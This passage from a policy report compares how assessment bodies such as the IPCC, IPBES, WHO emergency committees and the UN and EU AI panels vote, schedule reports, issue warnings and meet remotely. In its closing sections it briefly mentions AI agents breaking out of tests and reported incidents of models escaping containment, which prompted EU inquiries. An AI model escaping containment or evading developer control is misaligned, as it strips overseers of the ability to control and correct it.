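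Colombia tried to break the deadlock on the Thursday by moving that the panel use the UN Environment Assembly's rules until the session ended or the panel adopted its own. It asked for a vote if members declined. Many governments supported the motion. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, opposed it, as did Russia, Brazil, Argentina and several others. The chair ruled that the plenary would consider the motion, and a heated series of points of order followed. Colombia suspended the motion on Friday.

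The distinction between procedure and substance stopped being useful here, because a procedural vote would have decided who ran the panel. Choosing rules for a meeting seemed procedural, so on Colombia's reading the panel could vote on it. But the borrowed rules would have allowed a vote on the Eastern European seats in the bureau, the only contested ones, and Russia was determined to avoid a vote that its nominee might lose. A two-thirds threshold might not have helped Colombia much either. With 127 members voting, 43 could have blocked the motion, and the UN's Asia-Pacific group has more than 50 members, though not all of them were necessarily present or agreed with their spokesman.

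The location of the secretariat raised a similar problem. Kenya and Switzerland both made strong offers. One member suggested choosing between them by simple majority, but others refused. This is about as good a case for a vote as an assessment body will have, because the choice between Nairobi and Geneva is not a scientific question and it is hard to find a compromise between two cities. The meeting ended without a secretariat location, a trust fund, a date for the next session or an agenda.

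The panel's chair called an informal meeting in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026 to work on the draft rules, and ninety members sent representatives. Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* announces an online briefing on 14 December to help members prepare for the resumed plenary. The rules are still a draft, so the 2025 compromise has settled the dispute only in draft text, and nobody has yet used it to approve a scientific text.

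A new body could avoid some of this by adopting its voting rules in the same resolution that creates it. It should also list the decisions that count as procedural, including elections, venues and timetables, because governments will fight over the category once an outcome depends on it.

### Can a vote settle a scientific finding?

Neither a vote nor consensus can make a sentence true, so the objection to voting on science that the delegate raised in Punta del Este applies to consensus too. When governments agree by consensus on a sentence about a pesticide, they are still choosing together what a report will say, and each of them has a veto. If votes by governments are a bad test of scientific truth, consensus is a worse one, because it lets a single government remove a finding.

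The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, can vote when consensus fails, an option that the chemicals panel rejected. Under the wording in FAO's *Draft Amendment to the Rules of Procedure*, the commission must first make "every effort" to reach consensus on a standard. Voting has allowed it to adopt standards when members were almost evenly split. In 1995 it adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. In 2012 it adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67, also with seven abstentions. The 69 supporters were under 40 per cent of the commission's members.

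In both cases an expert committee had already assessed the safety of the residues, and governments then voted on the standard. The votes set standards that countries can rely on in trade disputes, but did not resolve the disagreement about safety. The European Union kept its bans on both, and China continued to ban ractopamine. A margin of two votes was too small to persuade the other side, and a 90 per cent rule would have produced no standard.

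Codex also shows the advantage of having experts judge whether the evidence supports a sentence and governments decide separately whether to endorse it or act on it. When one vote settles both questions, readers can't tell whether a "no" means that the sentence is false, badly worded or bad for exports.

Publishing the tally would help with this, but only if it included more than a percentage. Readers could confuse "endorsed by 90 per cent of governments" with "90 per cent likely to be true", and the figure could describe 54 governments or 174. A useful record would give the numbers for, against, abstaining and absent, name the governments, and let each explain its vote in a sentence or two. The vote to appoint the AI panel shows why the explanations matter. Four governments took part but did not vote in favour, and only the speeches make clear that neither the United States nor Ukraine was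 rejecting the 40 scientists as a group.

Recorded votes make it easier for governments to disown a text later. A government that let the text pass by consensus would find this awkward, but one that voted against it can always use that vote as an excuse. A few "no" votes can also make a well-established finding look controversial. It would be better to adopt uncontested findings without a vote and record votes only on the lines still in dispute.

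The scientists could publish a tally of their own votes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long worked this way with its outside advisers. In November 2020, it asked them whether one trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could serve as the main evidence that it worked. None said yes, ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June. The advisers' vote did not bind the agency, but because it was public, everyone could see that the agency had gone against their advice and ask why.

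A panel on catastrophic risk could print the results of both the experts' and the governments' votes beside a disputed sentence. If 38 of 40 experts thought the evidence supported a warning about engineered viruses and only 60 per cent of governments endorsed it, readers would learn that the resistance was mostly political. If the experts had split 22 to 18, readers would know that the science was unsettled. Naming the experts could expose them to pressure from their governments, so the panel might publish only the numbers and a short statement of the minority's reasons.

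## How often should the body meet and report?

IPCC governments have met about twice a year since their seventh assessment began in July 2023, and they still haven't agreed when its main reports will appear. The UN's AI panel, which has no plenary, published its first report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. Frequent meetings don't guarantee quick reports, and a body that meets often and reports quickly may still have no way to warn people in an emergency. The table therefore covers meetings, reports and emergency warnings separately.

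| Body | How often governments meet | How long a report takes | How fast an urgent warning can go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | About twice a year | About three years for a main report; five and a half to seven and a half years for a whole cycle since 2002 | No procedure |
| IPBES | About once a year | Three to four years, or about two on a fast track | No procedure, though one workshop report took three months |
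| UN AI panel | No plenary; the General Assembly can question the co-chairs twice a year | A year or less | Weeks to months, as a thematic brief |
| AI Safety Report | No plenary; government nominees met at least twice under the 2024 rules | About a year | Months, as a "Key Update" |
| Bressler and Alstott's panel | Once a year, with a longer meeting every five years | About two years, plus a summary every five years | No procedure |

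Under IPCC procedures, drafts stay confidential until governments have accepted the report. The IPCC can issue a technical paper without government approval, with the bureau acting as the editorial board. But the paper may only use material from existing IPCC reports, so it can't include new findings.

IPBES improvised a faster way to report during the Covid-19 pandemic. In July 2020, 22 experts met online to review how biodiversity loss contributes to pandemics, and IPBES published their report in October. Governments did not approve the report, so it had only the experts' authority.

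In *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bressler and Alstott propose letting working groups start reports at any time in the five-year cycle, so that a newly discovered danger would not have to wait for the next cycle. A report on it would still go through every stage. Delegates would save some time by voting between sessions, but the writing and reviews would take as long as for any other subject.

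### Where the years go in an IPCC cycle

The first IPCC assessment took less than two years. The intervals below are based on dates that Carbon Brief compiled and, for the seventh assessment, on the timetables still under discussion.

| Assessment | Start | Time to the last of the three main reports | Time to the synthesis report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | 1 year 9 months | 1 year 9 months |
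| Second | February 1992 | 3 years 10 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | September 1997 | 3 years 6 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | 6 years | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | 6 years 6 months | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh, fastest option | July 2023 | 5 years 2 months | Over 6 years |
| Seventh, slowest option | July 2023 | 6 years | Over 6 years |

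The seventh assessment's report on physical science is an example of how the time is spent. Before anyone writes a chapter, a scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline and governments agree on it. This took until early 2025, about 19 months into the cycle. A work plan by the IPCC (2025) gives the dates for the later steps. Governments and observer organisations had six weeks that spring to nominate authors, who first met in December. Their second meeting was due in April 2026, and outside experts had from 10 August to 2 October to review the first draft. Governments and experts then review a second draft together, the authors meet a fourth time, and governments review the draft summary. If the current plans hold, governments will approve it in April or May 2028.

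Review takes up a small part of the time needed to produce a report. Expert review normally lasts eight weeks and the two later rounds last at least eight weeks each, which makes about 24 weeks out of the more than three years between the call for authors and approval. Much of the remaining time is spent writing and answering reviewers. The sixth assessment's physical science report cited over 14,000 publications and drew about 78,000 comments, and its authors had other jobs. Authors also have to travel to meetings. The work plan allots about 7.1 million Swiss francs to author and drafting meetings for the three main reports, mostly for travel by people from developing countries and economies in transition.

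A yearly report avoids most of these steps. The AI panel doesn't recruit new authors for each report, and neither it nor the AI Safety Report has to wait for a plenary to agree on an outline or approve the text. Outside reviewers still read drafts of the AI Safety Report, but neither body gives every government eight weeks to review a draft. Of the missing steps, a small ministry would miss this review most, because it is the main chance to consult other departments.

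How often to produce a report also depends on how fast the evidence changes. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) covers nuclear war, pandemics, AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes and other risks in about 70 pages. A short overview like that can come out every year. A full assessment of supervolcanoes would change little from year to year, but one of AI would be badly out of date after five years. A panel for all catastrophic risks would do better to set a different interval for each risk than to put them all on Bressler and Alstott's five-year schedule.

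### The dispute over the seventh assessment

In January 2024, governments decided that the synthesis report would follow the three main reports and be ready by late 2029, according to the IPCC's *Progress with the Timeline of the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026). They have been unable to agree on dates for the three main reports, although in every earlier cycle they settled the timetable within two years. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* quotes the delegation of Antigua and Barbuda, which noted that the timetable is typically procedural and "not negotiated by governments".

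Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three IPCC reports in 2028, in time for the global stocktake. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this timeline, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). They accept the physical science report in spring 2028 but want more time for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions.

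Their main argument is that when two reports are out for review at once, a government with few climate officials has to read both while also preparing for climate negotiations. The IPCC procedures support this argument, since working group co-chairs should try to avoid such overlaps or keep them small. The co-chairs replied that the overlap was intentional, so that reviewers could compare the two drafts. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, pointed to another rule, that the IPCC should coordinate its sessions with related international meetings "to the extent possible".

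Kenya's focal point, Patricia Nying'uro, also argued that researchers in developing countries need longer to do studies and publish them before the IPCC stops accepting new papers. A later cut-off would admit more papers from everywhere, so it would raise these countries' share only if their researchers take longer to publish. They may well take longer, because they face greater barriers at journals, but a few extra months won't remove those barriers.

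The capacity argument is less convincing because most of the least developed countries and small islands, whose governments have the least capacity, appear to prefer the faster schedule. An island government that depends on the stocktake for stronger emission cuts may reasonably prefer a hurried review to a report that arrives too late. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but she also found some of the comments about inclusivity legitimate.

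The two sides also disagree about whether the 2028 schedule is rushed. Luxembourg argued that it was not, compared with the fifth assessment. But the fastest remaining option would deliver the last main report ten months earlier in the cycle than the fifth did, and the slowest would match the fifth. Saint Kitts and Nevis argued more convincingly that the seventh assessment needs less time than the sixth because it includes fewer special reports. The fastest option would also take about as long as the fourth assessment, though authors then had far fewer papers to read.

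Saudi Arabia called it "improper" to compress the cycle to suit an outside timetable, since the IPCC's mandate is broader than the stocktake. The IPCC had already discussed the mismatch between its cycle and the stocktake in 2017, when it considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. Bomzan recounts that the group that studied these options could not agree on one. Special reports would probably have been the easiest to adopt, because they wouldn't have required changing the rest of the cycle.

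In Lima in October 2025, the co-chairs proposed a compromise that would lengthen reviews and schedule approval of the last two reports for July and September 2028. Positions remained entrenched, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025). Work continued because governments approved it one year at a time. Skea explained that this was possible while the rival timetables had the same early steps, but that the timetables diverge during 2027.

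The argument over the timetable spread to the budget when some governments objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one option. The Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained that without a budget, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had. In December 2026, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief. They postponed the decision on the timetable until their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March.

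Skea had warned that all three reports could be ready in 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If that is right, the governments that want a slower schedule have largely got their way without persuading anyone, because decisions require consensus and the reports are delayed for as long as governments disagree. A decision in March might still make one of the 2028 options possible, because the authors have kept writing. But it would probably mean shorter reviews, which would strengthen the complaint about capacity.

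### Briefs and updates between reports

The first full AI Safety Report was out of date before it appeared. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Before the report came out on 29 January 2025, Bengio, its chair, added a note that described the results and warned that progress might stay fast or accelerate.

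Bengio could add the note because no government had to approve it. The IPCC has a much longer gap between evidence and publication. The physical science report of its sixth assessment covered papers accepted by 31 January 2021, and governments approved it that August. A six-month delay makes little difference to a projection of sea level in 2100, but what the most capable AI systems can do may change in that time.

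The AI Safety Report's team then began publishing Key Updates, shorter reports on a single theme. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for the risks, and the second, that November, covered technical safeguards. A smaller group wrote them with comments from senior advisers, and the updates seem to have had a lighter review than the full report. The report's second edition covered many of the same topics a few months later with more reviewers, so a mistake in an update would soon have been corrected.

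The UN panel has fewer safeguards against errors. The UN General Assembly asked the panel for one annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", which could mean chapters of that report or separate publications. The panel has chosen separate publications, which is more useful. But the resolution doesn't require outside review of the briefs, and there is no published account of who, apart from the members, checked the first one, on the Hugging Face break-in. The co-chairs' sessions with the General Assembly would be a good time to correct a brief.

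A separate group can write some of a panel's updates. Since 2023, the climate scientist Piers Forster and colleagues have published yearly estimates of warming, emissions and other indicators, using methods as close as possible to the IPCC's. Governments can use these figures until the next IPCC assessment. This works because the IPCC had already settled how to measure these indicators. AI has no equivalent set of agreed measurements yet, so a separate group reporting on AI would have to make many more judgements of its own.

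### Health emergency committees

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, allow the World Health Organization (WHO) to assemble outside experts within days of an outbreak. The WHO's Director-General keeps a roster of experts, and each government bound by the regulations can name one of them. When an outbreak looks serious, the Director-General picks an emergency committee, mostly from this roster. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected country, whose government can present its views.

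The committee advises on whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", the WHO's formal alarm, and on what governments should do, but the Director-General decides. Temporary recommendations to governments expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020. Its members disagreed, so they met again the next day. Their chair, Didier Houssin, said that opinion was split almost evenly. Some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the regulations allowed only a yes or a no. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could have declared one anyway but did not. The WHO knew of 584 cases that day. By the committee's next meeting, on 30 January, it knew of more than 7,800. The committee then recommended declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so.

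A review panel requested by governments concluded in 2021 that the World Health Organization could have declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. The panel also found that many countries did very little in the month after the declaration, so the delay may have mattered less than what governments did afterwards.

In July 2022, nine members of the WHO's emergency committee on mpox opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General, declared one two days after they met. A body that needed consensus, or even a simple majority, would not have done so. Whether he was right is debatable, but everyone knew that he had made the decision and that most of the advisers had disagreed.

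### Asteroid warnings

The two groups that handle asteroids grew out of recommendations that the UN General Assembly welcomed in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network consists of observatories and institutes that track asteroids and calculate their orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group consists of space agencies, which would plan how to deflect an asteroid.

The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an asteroid more than about 10 metres across has over a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Space agencies start to consider missions if the asteroid is also larger than about 50 metres and could strike within 50 years. They set these thresholds in advance so they don't have to debate whether to issue a warning for each asteroid.

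A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was probably 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten civilisation. Within a month, its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 per cent, and the network issued a warning on 29 January 2025. The space agencies discussed it in Vienna a few days later and decided to wait for better observations before recommending a mission. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell to 0.004 per cent within a week.

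This rise and fall came from better data, not from a mistake by the astronomers. Early observations fit many possible orbits, which pass through a long strip of space on the day of the possible impact. Better data shrink the strip, so while the Earth is still inside, it takes up a larger share and the probability of impact rises. If the strip shrinks until the Earth is outside it, the probability drops almost to zero. Most early warnings should therefore end the same way. The network published each new estimate, so the public could follow the risk as it fell.

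### What could an assessment body borrow?

The easiest feature to copy is a standing roster, a list of specialists who have agreed to serve and have already declared their interests. With a roster, the chair of a panel on catastrophic risk could put together a team within days, whereas the IPCC took months to nominate and select its current authors. The AI panel could start one now, since it may consult outside experts.

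Numerical thresholds are harder to transfer to other risks. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate its chance of hitting Earth, but there is no similar way to calculate the chance that an AI system escapes human control. A panel could use observable events as triggers instead. For example, it might commit to publishing a brief within 30 days if an AI agent breaks out of a test and into an outside system, or if an apparently engineered virus spreads between people in two countries. The panel would need to revise its list of triggers regularly, because a new danger may not resemble any event on it. But a fixed trigger would protect the panel from suspicion that it chose a case to embarrass a particular company or government.

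The panel should use a graded scale instead of the yes-or-no alarm that troubled the WHO's committee, so that experts can report a danger early without claiming more than they know. Astronomers rate asteroid threats on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10, and the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached 3. In 2024, governments added a "pandemic emergency" to the International Health Regulations, but that is a level above the existing alarm, so it would not have helped a committee that was unsure whether to sound the first one.

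Fast briefs get less thorough review, and an expiry date would help with this. Each brief could lapse after six months unless the panel confirmed it, perhaps after sending it to outside reviewers and governments. Readers would know that the first version was provisional, and the panel would have to revisit its early judgements, including any that were wrong.

Letting one official decide alone is harder to justify in an assessment body. The Director-General has that power because governments granted it in binding regulations, and because people can die while a decision is delayed. A scientific panel's warning commits nobody to act, so it needs less authority, but it depends more on readers believing that it reflects the experts' judgement. The AI panel could let its two co-chairs issue a warning together and require them to publish how many members agreed. Since one co-chair comes from a developed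 country and the other from a developing one, neither group of countries could easily dismiss the warning as the other's.

These features would help little if the panel could not get the evidence. The WHO's committee in January 2020 relied heavily on what China reported, and a brief on an AI incident relies on what the company discloses. By contrast, anyone with a good enough telescope can check an asteroid's orbit.

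## Does remote voting include more countries, and does it save time?

Under Bressler and Alstott's proposal, delegates would vote remotely between yearly meetings, so that the panel could start work on a new danger without waiting for the next meeting. This would save several months on a yes-or-no decision. It is less clear that remote voting would involve more governments. When the pandemic forced the IPCC and IPBES to move their plenaries online, some delegations found it easier to take part and others found it much harder.

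### Four ways to decide from a distance

In a live online negotiation, delegates bargain over a text by video. In a hybrid meeting, some delegates sit in the room and others join by video. In an electronic ballot, each government votes on a fixed text before a deadline. In a silence procedure, the organisers circulate a proposal, which passes unless someone objects in time.

| Practice | What a one-person delegation needs | What happens if it does not take part |
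|---|---|---|
| Live online negotiation | A stable connection and many free hours, often at night | The others agree on a text without it |
| Hybrid meeting | The same, and a way to reach people who are talking in the corridor | The same |
| Electronic ballot | Time to read the text, instructions from the capital and a secure login | Its missing vote may count for nothing or work against the proposal, depending on the rule |
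| Silence procedure | Time to read the text, instructions, and willingness to object, perhaps alone | It consents |

A ballot is the easiest of these for a small ministry, because one official can read the text during office hours, ask colleagues about it and vote a week later. But the official can only accept or reject the text, while a delegate in a live negotiation can get a sentence changed. A silence procedure, which counts no reply as consent, requires even less of governments that agree with a proposal. But a country may consent to a text that no one there has read, for example because the official responsible was on leave.

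Remote access also makes it easier to object. American officials reportedly used a teleconference for their last-day objections to the Global Environment Outlook. When approval requires consensus, a government that joins this way can block a text without having spent five days hearing the scientists explain it. A hybrid meeting could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for new objections.

### How much waiting a ballot saves

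If questions arise at random times and delegates can decide them only at a yearly meeting, the average wait for a decision is 6 months. A question that comes up the day after a meeting waits almost 12 months, and one that comes up the day before waits a day. In general, if a body meets every T months, the average wait is T/2 months.

| Ordinary meetings | Average wait | Average saving from a one-month ballot |
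|---|---|---|
| Twice a year, like the IPCC's | 3 months | 2 months |
| Once a year | 6 months | 5 months |
| Every five years | 30 months | 29 months |

The actual wait is longer because the agenda closes before the meeting starts. If meetings are T months apart and governments must submit proposals L months ahead, the average wait becomes T/2 + L months, since a proposal that misses the deadline has to wait for the following meeting. With a two-month deadline, the average rises to 8 months for yearly meetings and 32 months for five-yearly ones.

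The saving of 29 months applies to a body that chooses all its reports at the start of a five-year cycle. Bressler and Alstott's delegates would also meet every year, so remote voting would cut their average wait from 6 months to 1. Any body can also call a special meeting in an emergency, which could be quicker than a one-month ballot.

Choosing the topic is a small part of the work. A report that takes about two years under Bressler and Alstott's rules, including the one-month ballot on its topic, would take about 29 months on average if the topic had to wait for a yearly meeting, so the ballot saves about a sixth of the total time. A second ballot, on the finished report, would save less, because authors know the date of the next meeting and can aim to finish just before it. Drafting, expert review and delegates' comments would take as long as before.

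### Bargaining by ballot

A ballot is also a slow way to find wording that governments can accept. When a line fails, the authors learn how many governments rejected it, but not what those governments would accept instead. They have to guess at new wording and wait another month.

A dispute at the IPCC's in-person session in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023 shows the difference. The draft summary gave figures for how fast emissions must fall to limit warming to 1.5°C. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose writers observe such sessions, records that Tanzania, China, India and Saudi Arabia wanted the figures moved to a footnote, while Norway, the United States and others opposed this. Denmark suggested keeping the central estimates in the text and moving only the ranges, and Belgium suggested a table. After two informal huddles, China proposed putting all the figures in a table directly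 below the paragraph, and the authors agreed.

If governments had voted on the four ways of presenting the figures one at a time, with a month for each, the dispute could have taken four months. The delegates in Interlaken settled it within a week. A ballot might never have produced the table, because one side would have rejected every version with figures in the sentence and the other would have rejected every version that hid them. Delegates could also find such a compromise in an online meeting, so the advantage comes from live discussion and not necessarily from meeting in person.

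Skipping member approval of a report can also just postpone the bargaining. In June 2021, governments argued over how to mention two IPBES workshop reports, a quick one on pandemics and another on biodiversity and climate change. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–24 June 2021* (2021), some members refused to "welcome" the reports because members had not approved them and had had too little time to consider them. A smaller group had to negotiate a compromise, in which IPBES thanked the participants and invited its authors to use the reports where appropriate. The quick report was still worthwhile because it came out during the pandemic.

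### The IPCC's online sessions

The IPCC first approved a summary online in the summer of 2021, for its report on the physical science of climate change, and allowed two weeks for the session instead of the usual one. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) puts attendance at about 300 delegates over 11 meeting days. Most days had three plenary sessions of three hours each and as many meetings of authors and contact groups, held in parallel, and delegates worked more than 13 hours a day. The session finished less than an hour late, and Norway called it the best-organised approval the panel had ever seen.

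The technology mostly worked. Some speakers had to repeat themselves because of poor sound, and delegates who shared a room sometimes produced an echo. But people could zoom in on the figures and check a speaker's proposal in an automatic transcript. Fatigue was a bigger problem. Delegates working at night were often too tired to propose wording, so the authors had to work out what would satisfy them and come back with new text, which added another round to the discussion.

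One experienced delegate warned that this was "the easiest one" of the three main reports, and the next two sessions both finished late.

| Session | Format | Planned length | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science, July–August 2021 | Online | Two weeks | Less than an hour |
| Impacts and adaptation, February 2022 | Online | Two weeks | About 40 hours |
| Cutting emissions, March–April 2022 | Online | Two weeks | Three days |
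| Synthesis report, March 2023 | In person | One week | 49 hours |

Four sessions are too few to separate the effect of the format from that of the subject. Governments argue more over emission cuts than over physics, and the in-person session overran too. But the online sessions saved no time, because they took twice as many days and two of the three still finished late.

The evidence on attendance is mixed. The online session of February 2022 had more registered delegates than any earlier approval session. Yet Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–27 February 2022* (2022) records Australia's regret that many developing countries, including Pacific island states, were missing. The number of delegates can rise without any new country taking part, because a ministry that would have sent two people can register ten when nobody has to buy a plane ticket. Hoesung Lee, the IPCC's chair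 at the time, also spoke of a record number of delegates at the in-person session in 2023, so the 2022 record may be due more to growing interest in the reports than to the online format.

The IPCC (2022) promised its "best effort" to ensure that the schedule did not favour or disproportionately burden any region. But the support staff and interpreters for the third online session were in Europe, and delegates in the Pacific did most of their work at night. A session that runs from 9 am to 6 pm in Paris in summer runs from 7 pm to 4 am in Fiji. If it lasts 13 hours, it ends at 8 am in Fiji.

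Larger delegations coped by working in shifts, which a delegation of one cannot do. Even with shifts, China, Saudi Arabia and the United States each asked for more notice of when particular subjects would come up, so that the right person would be awake. After the February session, Saint Kitts and Nevis complained that a few delegations had taken up much of the time, so important sections in the second week got too little attention.

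Delegates made similar complaints at the end of the third session. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2022) reports that unstable connections and the lack of chances for a quick private talk slowed the session. Tanzania hoped it would be the last virtual session, and Jamaica described how hard it was for a small delegation to take part. Delegates from small and poor countries would have been the most likely to defend meeting online if it had clearly helped them, so these complaints suggest that it did not clearly help.

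Remote access was very valuable to Ukraine, which Russia invaded during the February session. Ukraine's delegates had to leave their homes but took part in the next session a few weeks later, several of them from bomb shelters. If that session had met only in person, they would have had to travel abroad in the first weeks of the war. A war or an epidemic can prevent a government's delegates from travelling when the subject matters most to it, so a panel on catastrophic risk has good reason to keep a remote option even if it usually meets in person.

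### Shorter days at IPBES

IPBES used a lighter schedule for its online plenary in June 2021. Participants met for four hours a day over nine working days, about 36 hours in total. To fit this schedule, IPBES showed some reports as recordings, collected comments on the main drafts beforehand and postponed some items to the next plenary. The members' main task was to agree on what two future assessments would cover. They had no summary for policymakers to approve, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin still describes the talks as often slow.

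The shorter days did not satisfy everyone. The Asia-Pacific group wanted online sessions to accommodate all time zones equally, and the United States asked for "time zone equity". The African group stressed the value of meeting in person, and the Latin American and Caribbean group warned that virtual meetings made the platform less effective. An Indigenous peoples' forum said its participants faced technical problems and difficult meeting hours.

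Only 80 of the 137 members submitted credentials. That is 58 per cent, close to the 62 per cent of IPCC members who attend a typical plenary. Credentials are an imperfect measure of attendance and the two bodies differ, but there is no sign in these figures that meeting online brought in governments that usually stay away.

IPBES's schedule would not have worked for an IPCC summary. The IPCC's first online approval used up to 99 hours of plenary time. At four hours a day, that would take up to 25 working days, or five weeks. Few small ministries could spare their climate official for half of each day over five weeks. To approve a text of that length online within two weeks, the session would need longer days.

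Members did see some benefits. They praised the secretariat for saving money in 2020, suggested that IPBES combine online and in-person work in future, and asked it to review what it had learned from meeting online.

### Silence in the General Assembly

In March 2020, the UN General Assembly could no longer meet in full in person. It authorised its president to circulate draft decisions under a silence procedure, in which a draft is adopted unless a member state objects by a deadline at least 72 hours away. On 2 April, the Assembly used this procedure to adopt a resolution calling for global solidarity against Covid-19. A rival Russian draft, which also opposed unilateral sanctions, failed because the European Union, the United States and others objected.

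That result shows the main objection to the silence procedure, that it gave each of the 193 members a veto. No member has a veto when the Assembly meets in person, because under the UN Charter it decides by a majority of members present and voting, or by two thirds on important questions. Normally, Russia could have asked for a vote on its draft. It might well have lost, but other governments would have had to state their positions, and no single member could have blocked the text.

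The deadline is another weakness. A 72-hour period that opens on a Friday afternoon closes on Monday afternoon, which leaves a small mission in New York very little time to get instructions from a capital many time zones away. If the instructions don't arrive in time, the mission's silence counts as consent. All members have the same formal veto, but governments with large missions can use it far more easily because they can read every draft and object to the ones they dislike.

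A draft that meets an objection under a silence procedure can still be adopted after changes. In June 2020, six countries, including Britain, India and the United States, objected to a draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary because a phrase about a common future resembled a slogan of China's leaders. Negotiators replaced the phrase, and governments adopted the declaration that September. The silence procedure helped here because it drew out a specific objection that negotiators could resolve.

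The IPCC has used the silence procedure for routine business, such as approving its revised 2020 and 2021 budgets in December 2020. The procedure would have failed at once in 2026, because the budget had become part of the dispute over the timetable. It is efficient when nobody objects, but a body can't always predict which matters will be disputed.

### Who had left Interlaken

Meeting in person can also exclude countries, as the end of the Interlaken session showed. The session began on Monday 13 March 2023 and was due to end on Friday evening. Delegates worked around the clock from Friday, and Lee closed the meeting at 7:35 pm on Sunday, 49 hours late.

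By Saturday night, many delegates had gone home, most of them from developing countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that no African delegate remained on Sunday. South America lost its last representative when Brazil's delegate announced that he had to leave. Many delegates from small island states had also left. China, India, Saudi Arabia and Mexico still spoke in the closing session, so the developing countries that remained were mostly large or rich.

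The IPCC's secretariat had offered to rearrange travel for all developing-country delegates whose flights left on Saturday, but almost none of them could stay to the end. IISD (2023) reports that many could not change their travel plans. Paying for a later flight is not enough if a delegate has to be back at work on Monday or has a visa that is about to run out.

The delegates who stayed agreed informally to change the text only where absolutely necessary, because adding or removing important information would be unfair to those who had left. They also defended some of the absent countries' interests. The authors had proposed replacing a list that named Africa, the least developed countries and small island states with a general phrase about developing countries. Norway and seven other governments objected that dropping the islands would be wrong when so many of their delegates were missing,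 and the published sentence still names the islands.

This was decent, but it is a weak safeguard. The Norwegian delegate could guess that the islands would want to stay on the list, but could not know what they thought about a less obvious change. And if the remaining governments had all wanted to shorten the sentence, no rule would have stopped them.

If an online meeting runs late, no one misses a flight. During the last night in Interlaken, India's delegate asked whether the panel needed to finish its work virtually, but Lee urged everyone to carry on. The panel could have paused for a week and finished the remaining paragraphs in a few short online sessions, and many of the missing governments could have rejoined. Few people wanted to prolong the process, which is understandable because the participants were exhausted and many of the unpaid authors were ill.

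The IPCC has since tried something similar, resuming its suspended Addis Ababa session online in December 2026. Meeting online let governments settle the urgent budget without another trip, but they remained deadlocked over the timetable.

Brazil and Mexico proposed other remedies, either planning longer sessions or paying for a second delegate from each developing country. Planning longer sessions is the simplest remedy, since approval sessions always overrun. But it would keep officials away from small ministries for more days, and governments may just reach the hard questions later. A second delegate would help at any session, including an online one, because the two delegates could take turns sleeping.

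### How the two AI panels meet

The UN's AI panel has no government delegates to bring together, but its 40 members live all over the world and have other jobs. According to Oweke, they meet mainly online. This makes it much easier for them to produce a yearly report and quick briefs. However, the panel hasn't published its rules, so outsiders can't tell how it treats members who miss a call or don't answer an email. When it describes a report as a "broad consensus", it may be counting members who didn't respond as agreeing.

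The panel that advises the European Commission on the AI Act has clearer rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the panel to adopt public rules of procedure by a simple majority. These must cover voting, "including through silence procedure". The EU reimburses members' travel. At least four fifths of members must be nationals of countries in the EU or its wider economic area, so most probably live within a few time zones of one another. This makes it much easier to find a convenient meeting time than it is for the UN panel.

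The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026. On 9 October, according to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of AI models. Its members then contributed questions to the information requests that the EU's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case in which a model had escaped containment and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel was therefore able to help with an urgent investigation within weeks, even though its members had only met online.

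The AI Act scientific panel first met in person on 23 November, in Brussels, with some members online. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a morning of updates on enforcement and an afternoon of detailed discussion about how to begin work on subjects like cyber risk and loss of control. This seems a sensible use of a day together, since it is harder to hold an open-ended discussion by video or email than to hold a vote.

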